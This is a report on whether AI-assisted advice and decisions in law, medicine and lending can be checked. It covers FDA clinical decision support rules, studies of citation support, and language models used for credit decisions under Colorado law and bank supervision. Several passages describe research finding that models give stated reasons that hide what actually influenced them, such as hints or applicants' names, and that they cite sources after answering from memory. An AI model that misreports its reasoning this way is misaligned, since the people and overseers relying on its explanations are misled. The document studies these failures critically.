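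Reading the cited cases does not reveal what the answer left out. If an answer cites only *Arturo D.*, the lawyer will find that the case supports the answer but does not mention *Lopez*. To find *Lopez*, the lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision. Hicks notes that citators come with paid research subscriptions, although the nonprofit Free Law Project is building a free one. Checking an answer is therefore likely to be harder for people who represent themselves, who already account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database.

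Cited authority would not be enough to explain a decision about a person. Suppose a language model had recommended prison for Eric Loomis and cited the statute that sets the maximum sentence for his offence. The judge could check that the statute exists and allows the sentence. But if the statute also allows a shorter sentence or probation, the citation does not explain why the model recommended prison. The citation would be just as accurate if the model had given too much weight to his 12 earlier arrests or relied on somebody else's arrest.

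## Clinical advice to doctors: letting the reader check the basis

Like a lawyer with a cited answer, a doctor who takes advice from software is responsible for the decision and needs to check the advice before acting on it. In the United States, software that lets the doctor do this may avoid regulation as a medical device. If the software is regulated as a device, its maker may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it.

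### The statutory test

Congress set the test in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the four conditions that a program must meet to fall outside the definition of a device:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns and signals from monitors such as an electrocardiogram.
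2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat an individual patient.

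Each condition concerns what the maker intends the software to do, so a maker does not have to prove that doctors review the basis. However, the FDA says that some developers may need to test this with users.

The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so a program that gave a patient the same recommendation with the same citations would be a device.

### What the FDA asks for in 2026

The statute does not define "basis", so a lot depends on how the FDA interprets it. The agency published its first final guidance in 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, objected to conditions in the guidance that were arguably not in the statute. The FDA issued a revision on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a new version on 29 January.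 Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the January changes incremental. The guidance is not binding, and the statute has not changed.

The revision is more lenient towards software that gives a single answer. The FDA interprets the third condition as requiring a list of options, which a lone risk score does not provide. But it now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. In the FDA's public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials confirmed that this policy can cover a single risk score.

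The FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language the software's general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, whether or not the software is complex or secret. It also recommends that the software show the doctor which inputs it needs and whether any are missing for this patient. Most of this describes the model as a whole. A doctor who knows that a model did well on 50,000 similar patients can judge how far to trust it in general, but still doesn't know why it gave this patient a high score. The FDA comes closest to asking for that explanation when it says that seeing how the logic applied to the patient will help the doctor understand the basis for the advice. Because the agency does not require a model that people can read, an opaque model with good documentation could probably qualify.

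Time pressure can disqualify even a readable model. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. A program that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, however clear its explanation. The agency will not enforce the rules against software that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to score the risk of future heart attacks and similar events, but software that scores the same risk over the next 24 hours is a device. Officials added in March that not every 24-hour prediction fails the condition, and that use in acute care is not decisive on its own.

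The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. It says urgency makes this worse, but it cites only a 2004 aeronautics conference paper as support.

The same test applies to software that uses a large language model. Asked about such software at the same briefing, an FDA official said it may meet the fourth condition if it sufficiently enables the doctor to review the basis for its advice.

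### A points score, a risk alert and a cited answer

CURB-65, a bedside score for pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol/L, a breathing rate of 30 or more a minute, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A 70-year-old with a urea of 9 and none of the other problems scores 2, which suggests considering hospital care. The doctor can check both facts and redo the sum in seconds, and can also see what the score leaves out, such as severe asthma, and allow for it.

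Suppose a boosted-tree model instead reports a high risk of death for the same patient, with attributions of +0.5 for urea and +0.3 for age. The doctor can still check the urea result, and might notice that someone typed 90 instead of 9. If the model had lowered the patient's risk because of asthma, the attributions might show that too. But the size of each attribution depends on the reference group, and the attributions don't show whether it is medically right to weigh urea so heavily. They are most useful here for finding errors in the data.

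A language model might answer that a guideline recommends considering hospital care for this patient, and link to the relevant page. This gives the doctor evidence for the advice but not the model's reasons, unless the answer also compares the patient's details with the guideline's criteria. One of the FDA's examples of acceptable software lists treatment options for kidney failure and describes how the patient's data match the criteria in the guidelines, so the doctor can repeat the matching. Citations therefore suit the fourth condition best when the advice applies a published rule. If the model is balancing several illnesses that no guideline covers together, the doctor can check each cited fact but not how the model weighed the illnesses against each other.

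*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to combine feature attribution with a grounded language model. The prototype predicts diabetes with a random forest, explains the prediction with LIME, and gives the result to a language model that can search a medical reference library. The language model also makes its own prediction. The system shows the language model's explanation only when the two predictions agree.

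Agreement between the two models is a weak safeguard. In a preliminary test on public diabetes records, the forest was right for 75% of patients and the language model for 71%, and they agreed on 82%. These figures imply that both were wrong for about 18% of patients, so about 22% of the explanations that passed the filter would have supported a wrong prediction. The two models can also agree for different reasons, in which case a well-sourced explanation from the language model would wrongly describe how the forest reached its prediction.

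### Measuring citation support

Citation support means that the cited passage backs the statement it is attached to. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, describe an automated way to measure it, called SourceCheckup:

1. GPT-4 writes a question based on a medical web page.
2. The model under test answers the question and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into statements that can be true or false separately.
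4. A program downloads each source.
5. GPT-4 compares every statement with every source and judges whether the source supports it.

Splitting an answer into statements matters because one sentence often makes several claims. In the paper's example, an answer says that 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with two copies of a certain gene variant have documented disease from iron overload. This is split into two statements, one for each sex, because a source might give only the figure for men.

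The table extends this into an invented answer with four statements and five citations.

| Statement | Sources cited for it | Cited sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| 28.4% of these men have the disease | A, B | A |
| 1.2% of these women have it | A | A |
| The treatment is to remove blood regularly | C, D | None |
| Close relatives should have a test | None | None |

Citation recall, the share of statements that their cited sources support, is 2 of 4, or 50%. Citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement, is 2 of 5, or 40%. Low recall leaves the doctor with unsupported claims, and low precision wastes the doctor's time on irrelevant pages.

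Published studies often calculate this rate by slightly different rules. Suppose source B also describes the treatment. SourceCheckup would count the third statement as supported, because it accepts support from any source in the answer, and the score would be 75%. A study that ignored statements without citations would count 2 of 3 as supported, or 67%. SourceCheckup's strictest measure is the share of answers with every statement supported, and this answer would not count toward that share.

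Judging whether a source supports a statement is also partly a matter of opinion. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average, and GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three doctors 88% of the time.

A developer needs to know why an answer lacks support. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of a system that answers questions from cancer patients' files, reviewers sorted the failures into three kinds: the system found the right document but ignored or misread it, the search missed the document, or the file did not contain the information. Better search would fix only the second kind.

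A source that fully supports a claim may still be a poor guide to treating a particular patient. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. For example, a trial in young men might support a statement about a dose word for word but be a poor basis for treating an 85-year-old woman.

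### SourceCheckup's results and newer ones

The published version of the study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models on 800 questions, producing 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the answer. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

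The 2024 version, with 1,200 questions and older models, gives more detail on the difference that search makes.

| Model, January 2024 | Links that worked | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

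Search almost eliminated GPT-4's dead links, but about three in ten of its statements were still unsupported. Even when asked for sources, GPT-4 with search gave none in more than 20% of its answers. If those answers were of average length, they account for about two-thirds of its unsupported statements. A missing source is less dangerous than an irrelevant one, because a doctor can notice it without opening any links.

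Support also varied with the type of question. GPT-4 with search fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% of its answers to questions from a Reddit medical forum. A high score on textbook questions may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model supports its answers to the messier questions patients ask.

Newer models still cite badly from memory. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) tested three models by telling them to support every clinical claim with a PubMed number, which identifies a paper in the main medical database. Claude Opus 4.6 cited 577 different papers, of which 15.3% were clinically relevant and 78.9% came from unrelated fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-v3 did worse, with 11.8% and 10.4% relevant. The PubMed numbers led to real papers, so a doctor who checked only that each paper existed would have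 found nothing wrong.

Search tools do better, but not reliably. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) and examined its AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. An automated classifier found that cited pages supported 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. The classifier was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 56.7%, with a margin of about 12 points either way. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, when a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

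This is a consumer product, and its users are not the professionals in the FDA's test. The questions were also longer than most searches. Even so, the result shows that a current system with access to the whole web can leave a large share of its cited claims unsupported.

The best recent comparison of AI tools that doctors use is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). It asked 149 US doctors to compare answers from OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical search tool, with answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main test used 620 real questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Each doctor judged questions from their own specialty without knowing which system had written each answer. The study did not measure whether doctors could check the basis for an answer.

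OpenEvidence came first on all five measures. Its wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points on accuracy and by 38.8 on source quality. But in the main analysis, the doctors rated source quality and ease of checking without seeing the citations. A third of them also saw the citations, with similar results. The doctors agreed on ease of checking only slightly more than they would by chance, with a kappa of 9%, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement. They submitted each comparison after a median of about two minutes, which leaves very little time to open sources.

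The ratings are good evidence that doctors prefer these answers. They do not show how often OpenEvidence's citations support its statements, which a doctor who relies on them needs to know. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, although outside researchers agreed on the plan and analysed the data. Only 1.2% of the doctors it contacted completed the evaluation.

### Answering from memory and citing afterwards

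A citation can be correct and still unfaithful, as in the earlier example of a model that answers from its training that Berlin is Germany's capital and then searches for a supporting page. In medicine, a model might take a dose from its training and cite a current guideline that happens to give the same dose. A doctor who opens the guideline is safe, because the dose is right. But if the guideline later changes, the model may keep giving the old dose and citing the new page, even if the maker has updated the library.

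Researchers test for this by changing the sources and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose a passage gives a dose of 5 mg, and the model answers "5 mg" and cites the passage.

- Removal: the researcher deletes the passage and asks again. If the answer is still 5 mg, the model did not need that passage. It may have used its memory or another passage with the same fact, so a careful test removes every passage that contains it.
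- Alteration: the researcher changes the passage to 8 mg. If the model now answers 8 mg, the passage influenced the answer. If it still answers 5 mg and cites the altered passage, the citation is both unfaithful and unsupported.
- Planting: the researcher copies words from the answer into an irrelevant document and sees whether the citation moves there, as Khan and Bhuyan did with the Batman cartoon.

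In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, three of the SourceCheckup researchers, gave models more than 1,200 questions in six areas, including drug doses, along with passages whose answers they had changed by small or large amounts. The models replaced their own correct answers with the false ones more than 60% of the time. They were less likely to do so when the altered value was far from the truth.

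These results complicate the case for faithfulness, because a model that faithfully repeats an altered dose from its source gives dangerous advice. A model that ignores an absurd dose is relying on its memory, but a good pharmacist would do the same. The safest output for a doctor would report the conflict, for example with a warning that the cited page gives a dose well outside the usual range.

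Google's AI Overviews show a pattern consistent with answering from memory. Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against criteria that doctors wrote for each question. An overview's score for accuracy and completeness was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. Overviews with no sources scored 40.4%, and those with sources 39.2%. Agnoli and colleagues note that other explanations are possible, such as poor sources, and that telling them apart would require comparing the same model's answers with and without retrieved pages.

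### Whether explanations help doctors catch errors

The fourth condition of the FDA's test is useful only if doctors who can review the basis of bad advice then reject it. Trials with deliberately faulty software suggest that doctors often fail to reject it.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised online study of 457 US hospital clinicians. Each clinician read written cases with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing the patient's breathing failure. Some cases came with predictions from a standard model and some with predictions from a biased one, which might, for example, favour pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the predictions with or without explanations, which were heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray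 behind each prediction.

| Help from the model | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without help |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The biased model's heat maps could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Showing the heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points, which could be due to chance. The trial is indirect evidence about the advice the exemption covers, because software that reads X-rays fails the FDA's first condition and a heat map is harder to interpret than a list of points.

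A later experiment, *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024), found that a more specific explanation can make correct advice more persuasive without making wrong advice easier to spot. It gave 220 doctors simulated AI advice on chest X-rays, explained either by marking the suspicious area or by showing similar images from past cases. When the advice was correct, doctors were right 92.8% of the time with marked areas and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively.

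Written advice can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. One group could consult sound advice from ChatGPT on six cases, and the other got advice with deliberate errors on three of them. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The trial was small, but its participants had more training in these tools than most doctors have.

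Citations give a doctor something firmer to check than a heat map does, but none of these trials set out to test them. Whether they help depends on how doctors check. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, doctors said they relied on their own knowledge and gut feeling, reread the answer and asked the model further questions. Some looked at which sources it had used, and seeing references gave them a sense of security. Recognising a reputable source is a much weaker check than reading the cited passage. It would have missed most of the unsupported statements in SourceCheckup, because the models there mainly cited well-known health sites.

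Doctors may not have time to read every passage, even when the decision is not urgent. The AI Overviews that included citations cited 8.5 sources on average. At a minute per source, checking one such answer would use more than half of a 15-minute appointment.

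## Loan applications read by language models

A lawyer or doctor can check a cited answer against its source, but no source shows whether a particular applicant will repay a loan. A lender that uses a language model has to justify a refusal another way, and the options depend on what the model does. It might make the decision, write up the reasons for another model's decision, or turn the application into simple facts that an interpretable model uses to decide.

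### Asking the model to decide

In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) tested a language model as the decision-maker on HELOC, a dataset FICO released in 2018. It covers borrowers with home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on a house. The researchers turned each row of credit-report figures into text and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, whether the borrower was at risk of default.

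Half the borrowers in the test set were at risk. The model was right 50.7% of the time, about as often as a coin toss, and it called 81% of the borrowers risky. For every 100 borrowers, those two figures imply roughly these results:

| | Model says at risk | Model says not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 borrowers at risk | 41 | 9 |
| 50 borrowers not at risk | 40 | 10 |

Good borrowers were almost as likely as bad borrowers to be classified as bad. Butler and colleagues warn that overall accuracy can hide this kind of failure. In a group where 80% of borrowers were at risk, a model with the same error rates would be right about 70% of the time and might look useful.

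This is weak evidence about language models in general. Butler and colleagues tested one small model on three samples of 100 borrowers, with no past cases to learn from. Column names such as "Months Since Last Illegal Trade" and "Percentage Of Legal Trades" may also have distorted its ratings. In a US credit report a trade is an account, so these columns probably record late payments, but the words "illegal trade" could easily lead a model to rate someone as a bad risk.

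The same model did much better when the categories were self-explanatory. It sorted news stories into four topics with 89.7% accuracy, the best result of any method in the study. A lender therefore can't assume that a model that reads well can also judge credit risk. The lender has to test the model on its own past loans and count the errors separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted.

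### Whether its stated reasons are the real ones

A language model that refuses a loan can also give reasons, as the Erste Bank prototype does when it checks a company loan against the lending policy. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Butler and colleagues note that the stated reasons may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

Researchers test a language model's stated reasons by changing the prompt in a way that alters the model's answer, then checking whether its explanation mentions the change. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In some tests the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the correct option in every worked example was A. These changes lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. The models rarely mentioned the changes and instead gave other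 reasons for the wrong answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar test on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had made the model switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates are not estimates for a system that a bank might buy today.

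A lender should worry most about hints in the applicant's own file, such as a name that suggests the person's race or sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed the names on job applications and added realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or sex had played a part. That experiment concerned hiring, and the direction of the bias could be different in lending, but a lender can run the same test:

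1. Take a few thousand real applications and make a second copy of each that differs only in the name.
2. Run every copy several times, because the model's answer can vary from run to run.
3. Compare the refusal rates for the two sets of names.
4. Search the stated reasons for any mention of the name or what it suggests.

Suppose the model refuses 40 of 100 applicants under one set of names and 46 under the other. The name made the difference for at least six of the 46. Their letters might all cite card debt or a short credit history, and every fact in them might be true. An applicant who read only their own letter could not discover the bias, and neither could a loan officer who checked the letters one at a time.

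The lender can also test a stated reason. If the model's stated reason for a refusal is high card use, the lender can lower the card use in the file and run the model again. An approval supports the stated reason. If the model still refuses the loan, the reason may be false, or another problem in the file may have been enough for a refusal by itself. The lender would have to change several facts together to find out which.

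Such tests can expose false reasons, but they can't prove that a list of reasons is complete, because the lender can only test the influences it thinks of. Regulation B requires a US lender to state the principal reasons accurately, and a language model's own explanation is not enough evidence that the lender has done so.

### Writing up another model's reasons

A lender can avoid this problem by leaving the decision to a conventional scoring model and using the language model only to write the letter. In Pratama and Tseng's system, a very small language model did this badly, citing factors against the applicant that had lowered the applicant's risk.

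*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three larger models: GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a set of boosted trees on 39,239 Lending Club loans with 24 inputs. For each of 500 loans, they ranked the inputs by their contribution to the prediction, using SHAP for the trees and the model's weights for the logistic regression.

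In the first experiment, the language models received the ranking and had to return it in a fixed format. They did so without error in 2,999 of 3,000 attempts. In the other, Claude changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". A borrower who received a letter with this error would check the wrong period and might conclude that the lender had invented a late payment.

In the second experiment, the language models received the borrower's data, the predicted risk and whether the borrower had defaulted, but not the ranking. They had to name the four most important inputs. Geng and colleagues chose four because refusal notices usually give only a few reasons. The table shows the average share of the four that matched the reference ranking.

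| Language model | Examples in the prompt | Match, logistic regression | Match, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | None | 19.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 6.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 6.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Two | 51.5% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two | 41.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Two | 18.2% | 20.4% |

Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would give an average match of 16.7%. Without examples, three of the models' six results were worse than chance, and the best was only slightly better. Giving the models two other borrowers with their correct rankings helped, but the best result for the boosted trees still averaged only about one and a half correct reasons out of four.

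Some of the mismatch may come from the reference ranking. For the logistic regression, Geng and colleagues multiplied each weight by the borrower's value for that input. Unless the inputs are first centred on their averages, this compares the borrower with a hypothetical borrower whose inputs are all zero. A language model that sensibly named what was unusual about the borrower might then score badly. But this objection does not apply to the SHAP rankings, where the results without examples were also poor.

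The language models could not have done much better in the second experiment because they had no access to the scoring model. They could only guess from general knowledge what usually makes a loan risky. Such a guess can sound reasonable, so a loan officer might not notice that it had nothing to do with the decision. The lender should always give the language model the calculated reasons.

Copying a ranked list is also easier than writing a letter. The lists in the first experiment did not say whether each input had raised or lowered the risk, and they contained no sentences. Before a letter goes out, somebody or some program would need to check that:

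- every factor in the letter is on the supplied list, with the same meaning and the same time period
- every factor that the letter counts against the applicant did raise the predicted risk
- no principal reason is missing
- every figure matches the applicant's file
- the letter adds no advice or explanation that the lender has not tested on the scoring model.

Ordinary software can do most of these checks if the language model returns each factor, its direction and its value as separate fields. Checking free prose is harder, and a second language model used to check it would make its own mistakes. A lender could instead approve one sentence for each possible factor and have a program insert the right ones, which seems safer for the notice itself. The language model could still translate the notice or answer the applicant's questions about it, although those answers would need similar checks.

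Even a letter that passes every check inherits the weaknesses of the attributions, including their dependence on the reference group.

### Turning the application into yes-or-no questions

Butler and colleagues' alternative to asking for a verdict is to have the language model write ten yes-or-no questions and answer them for each borrower. A logistic regression then makes the prediction from the answers. The method has five steps:

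1. The language model reads a description of the task and some past cases with their outcomes, and proposes ten questions.
2. It answers the questions for every past case, so each borrower becomes a row of ten ones and zeros.
3. The logistic regression learns a weight for each question from these rows and the known outcomes.
4. A program removes each question in turn to see how much accuracy falls. It reports the results to the language model, along with examples of borrowers whom the regression misclassified.
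5. The language model keeps the useful questions and replaces the others. If the new set predicts better in cross-validation, where the program repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, it becomes the current set.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to 15 rounds. For a new borrower, the prediction is

log odds of being at risk = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₀f₁₀

where each f is 1 for yes and 0 for no, each w is the weight of that question, and b is a constant. This is an additive model like the one for pneumonia, but each curve has only two values. Six of the ten HELOC questions, slightly reworded, were:

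| Question | Size of weight |
|---|---|
| Are card balances above 40% of the credit limits? | 0.652 |
| Are there fewer than 15 satisfactory accounts? | 0.539 |
| Was the last "illegal trade" between 0 and 12 months ago? | 0.505 |
| Is the oldest account under 100 months old, with at least three new accounts in the past year? | 0.374 |
| Were there at least three inquiries in six months, with no more than 25 accounts in total? | 0.131 |
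| Are instalment loan balances above 85%? | 0.050 |

Suppose a borrower uses 45% of their card limits and has 12 satisfactory accounts. The published weights have no plus or minus signs, but the wording suggests that every yes raises the risk. If so, these two answers add 1.191 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds of being at risk by about 3.3. Lowering card use to 40% would nearly halve the odds, but lowering it from 90% to 41% would not change them, because the answer would still be yes.

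A lender could use these answers almost directly as the reasons for a refusal, and Butler and colleagues designed them with such notices in mind. They add that establishing legal validity would also require audits for fairness and for inputs that stand in for race or sex, and a review by credit experts. An expert would surely object to the third question, which has the third-largest weight. A lender who based a notice on it would accuse the borrower of illegal trading, when the column probably records a missed payment. The expert can find this mistake because the question is readable. When the language model decided directly, the same column name may have affected its decisions, but no one could see how.

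The ten questions also predicted default much better than the language model did directly:

| Method | Accuracy on HELOC | Spread across three test samples |
|---|---|---|
| Language model decides directly | 50.7% | ±1.7 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 62.3% | ±6.0 |
| Logistic regression on the first ten questions | 65.3% | ±5.7 |
| Logistic regression on the revised questions | 69.0% | ±2.2 |

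The 18-point lead over direct decisions is far too large to be due to the choice of sample. However, the logistic regression had learned from 400 past cases, and the language model deciding directly had not. Revising the questions added only 3.7 points, which is less than the spread for the first set, so it is unclear how much the extra rounds helped. On the news stories, revision lowered accuracy slightly, from 82.7% to 81.3%.

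HELOC is a table of numbers, which Butler and colleagues turned into text before testing any of the methods. They did not report how well a points table, an additive model or boosted trees would do on the original numbers. A lender with data like these should try those three models first, since it may not need a language model.

The language model doesn't have to answer the questions it suggests, even if they turn out to be useful. One line of code can check, without error, whether a borrower has fewer than 15 satisfactory accounts. The lender could therefore use the language model once, to suggest questions, and leave it out of every lending decision. An auditor could then reproduce each prediction exactly.

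A language model is more useful when the information is not in a table. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025), a review of 60 papers, describes the main attraction as the ability to use free text, such as analyst reports, company disclosures and economic news. For a small business loan, a lender might ask whether the business plan names any likely customers. No simple program can answer that, so the language model has to make a judgement, and nobody can see how it reaches that judgement.

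This leaves less of the decision opaque than a direct verdict would. An applicant who learns that the system answered "no" to the question about customers can point to the page that names them, and a loan officer can settle the matter by reading it. The lender can also have people answer the same questions for a sample of applications and measure how often the model agrees with them. The lender should repeat the name test for each question, because a model that reads business plans more generously for some groups would bias the score.

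Small error rates add up, as they do in the COMPAS questionnaire. If 5% of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, about 40% of applicants will have at least one wrong answer out of ten. Most of these errors would not change the decision, but the lender can't know how many do without checking. Butler and colleagues recommend validating the answers separately from the final predictions.

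A concept bottleneck model predicts only through named, readable features. Gao and colleagues explain that the bottleneck often lowers accuracy, because the chosen concepts may leave out something useful. Some designs therefore add a side channel that carries other information from the network to the prediction. This is risky for a lender, because the readable features would no longer account for the whole decision, and the principal reason for a refusal might come through the side channel.

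### Colorado's law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and covers lending, jobs, housing, insurance and several other areas. It regulates technology that uses personal data to produce outputs such as scores, recommendations or classifications, if the output materially influences a decision about someone. To materially influence a decision, the output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor.

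Under this test, the law clearly covers a language model that recommends refusing a loan. It most likely also covers a system that scores applicants from yes-or-no answers, even if the language model supplies only the answers. The law exempts tools used solely to summarise or draft material for human review, and it also excludes the routine communication of decisions. It therefore probably wouldn't cover a language model that only writes the decision letter, but it would cover the scoring model behind the letter.

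The exemption for summaries may be hard to apply. A language model that condenses a 40-page file for a loan officer has to leave some details out. A summary that lists the applicant's jobs and dates is plainly exempt. One that calls the employment history unstable arguably contains an inference, and the lender may lose the exemption if that inference leads the officer to refuse the loan.

Within 30 days of refusing an application, the lender must describe in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. The applicant can correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision.

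The statute requires the human reviewer to have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output, but it does not require the lender to tell the applicant the principal reasons. A lender whose language model makes the decisions would struggle to give the reviewer those factors, since it could offer little more than the model's own explanation.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, published in August 2026, would go further. They would require the notice to state the principal reasons specifically and accurately, and to disclose any score among those reasons. A lender that could not accurately explain why its system had influenced the decision would be breaking the law. Lenders would therefore take a serious risk by letting a language model decide and relying on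 untested explanations.

Most refused borrowers would notice little difference, because Regulation B already entitles them to the principal reasons. The draft lets a lender use its federal notice if the lender adds the information about the system and the applicant's rights. The new duty would matter more for decisions that need no federal notice. In one of the draft's examples, a bank sends a card debt to collectors because its system has inferred that the customer is unlikely to repay.

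The department revised the draft on 6 October. The draft presumes that a system's output influenced a decision if the person deciding looked at the output and reached the same conclusion. The lender can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that its employee independently reviewed substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate tools, since a careful loan officer will often agree with an accurate model.

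That criticism is reasonable, but the alternative has a weakness too. The trials with doctors show that people often follow a computer's bad advice even when they could have known better, and a loan officer may sincerely but mistakenly believe that they decided independently. Since the lender holds the records of what its employee read and did, it seems fair to ask the lender to prove that the officer decided independently.

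According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, the attorney general must adopt final rules by the time the law takes effect, so the details could still change. How strictly the state will enforce them is also unclear. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general intends to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, wrote that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI sued over the law's predecessor. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the compliance date.

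### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors care more about whether a bank's models could cause it losses than about what it tells applicants. In April 2026 the three main US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. It describes good practice for building, testing and monitoring models, mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not binding, but the agencies can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

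A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, including large language models, because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain in scope. A logistic regression that predicts default from ten yes-or-no answers is covered, but a language model that reads the same file and refuses the loan is not. The guidance does not specify how to treat a language model that supplies the ten answers. A bank would be wise to test it along with the regression, because the regression's prediction depends on those answers.

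The exclusion still leaves banks responsible for testing their language models. Under the footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance, and Regulation B applies whatever kind of model the bank uses. The guidance also recommends methods that would work for a language model, such as comparing its outputs with real outcomes and with those of other models. Either comparison would have exposed the failure in the HELOC experiment.

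In Canada, Guideline E-23 from the federal banking supervisor, OSFI, takes effect in May 2027 and includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. A Canadian bank that used a language model to score borrowers would probably have to manage it under the same guideline as its other credit models.
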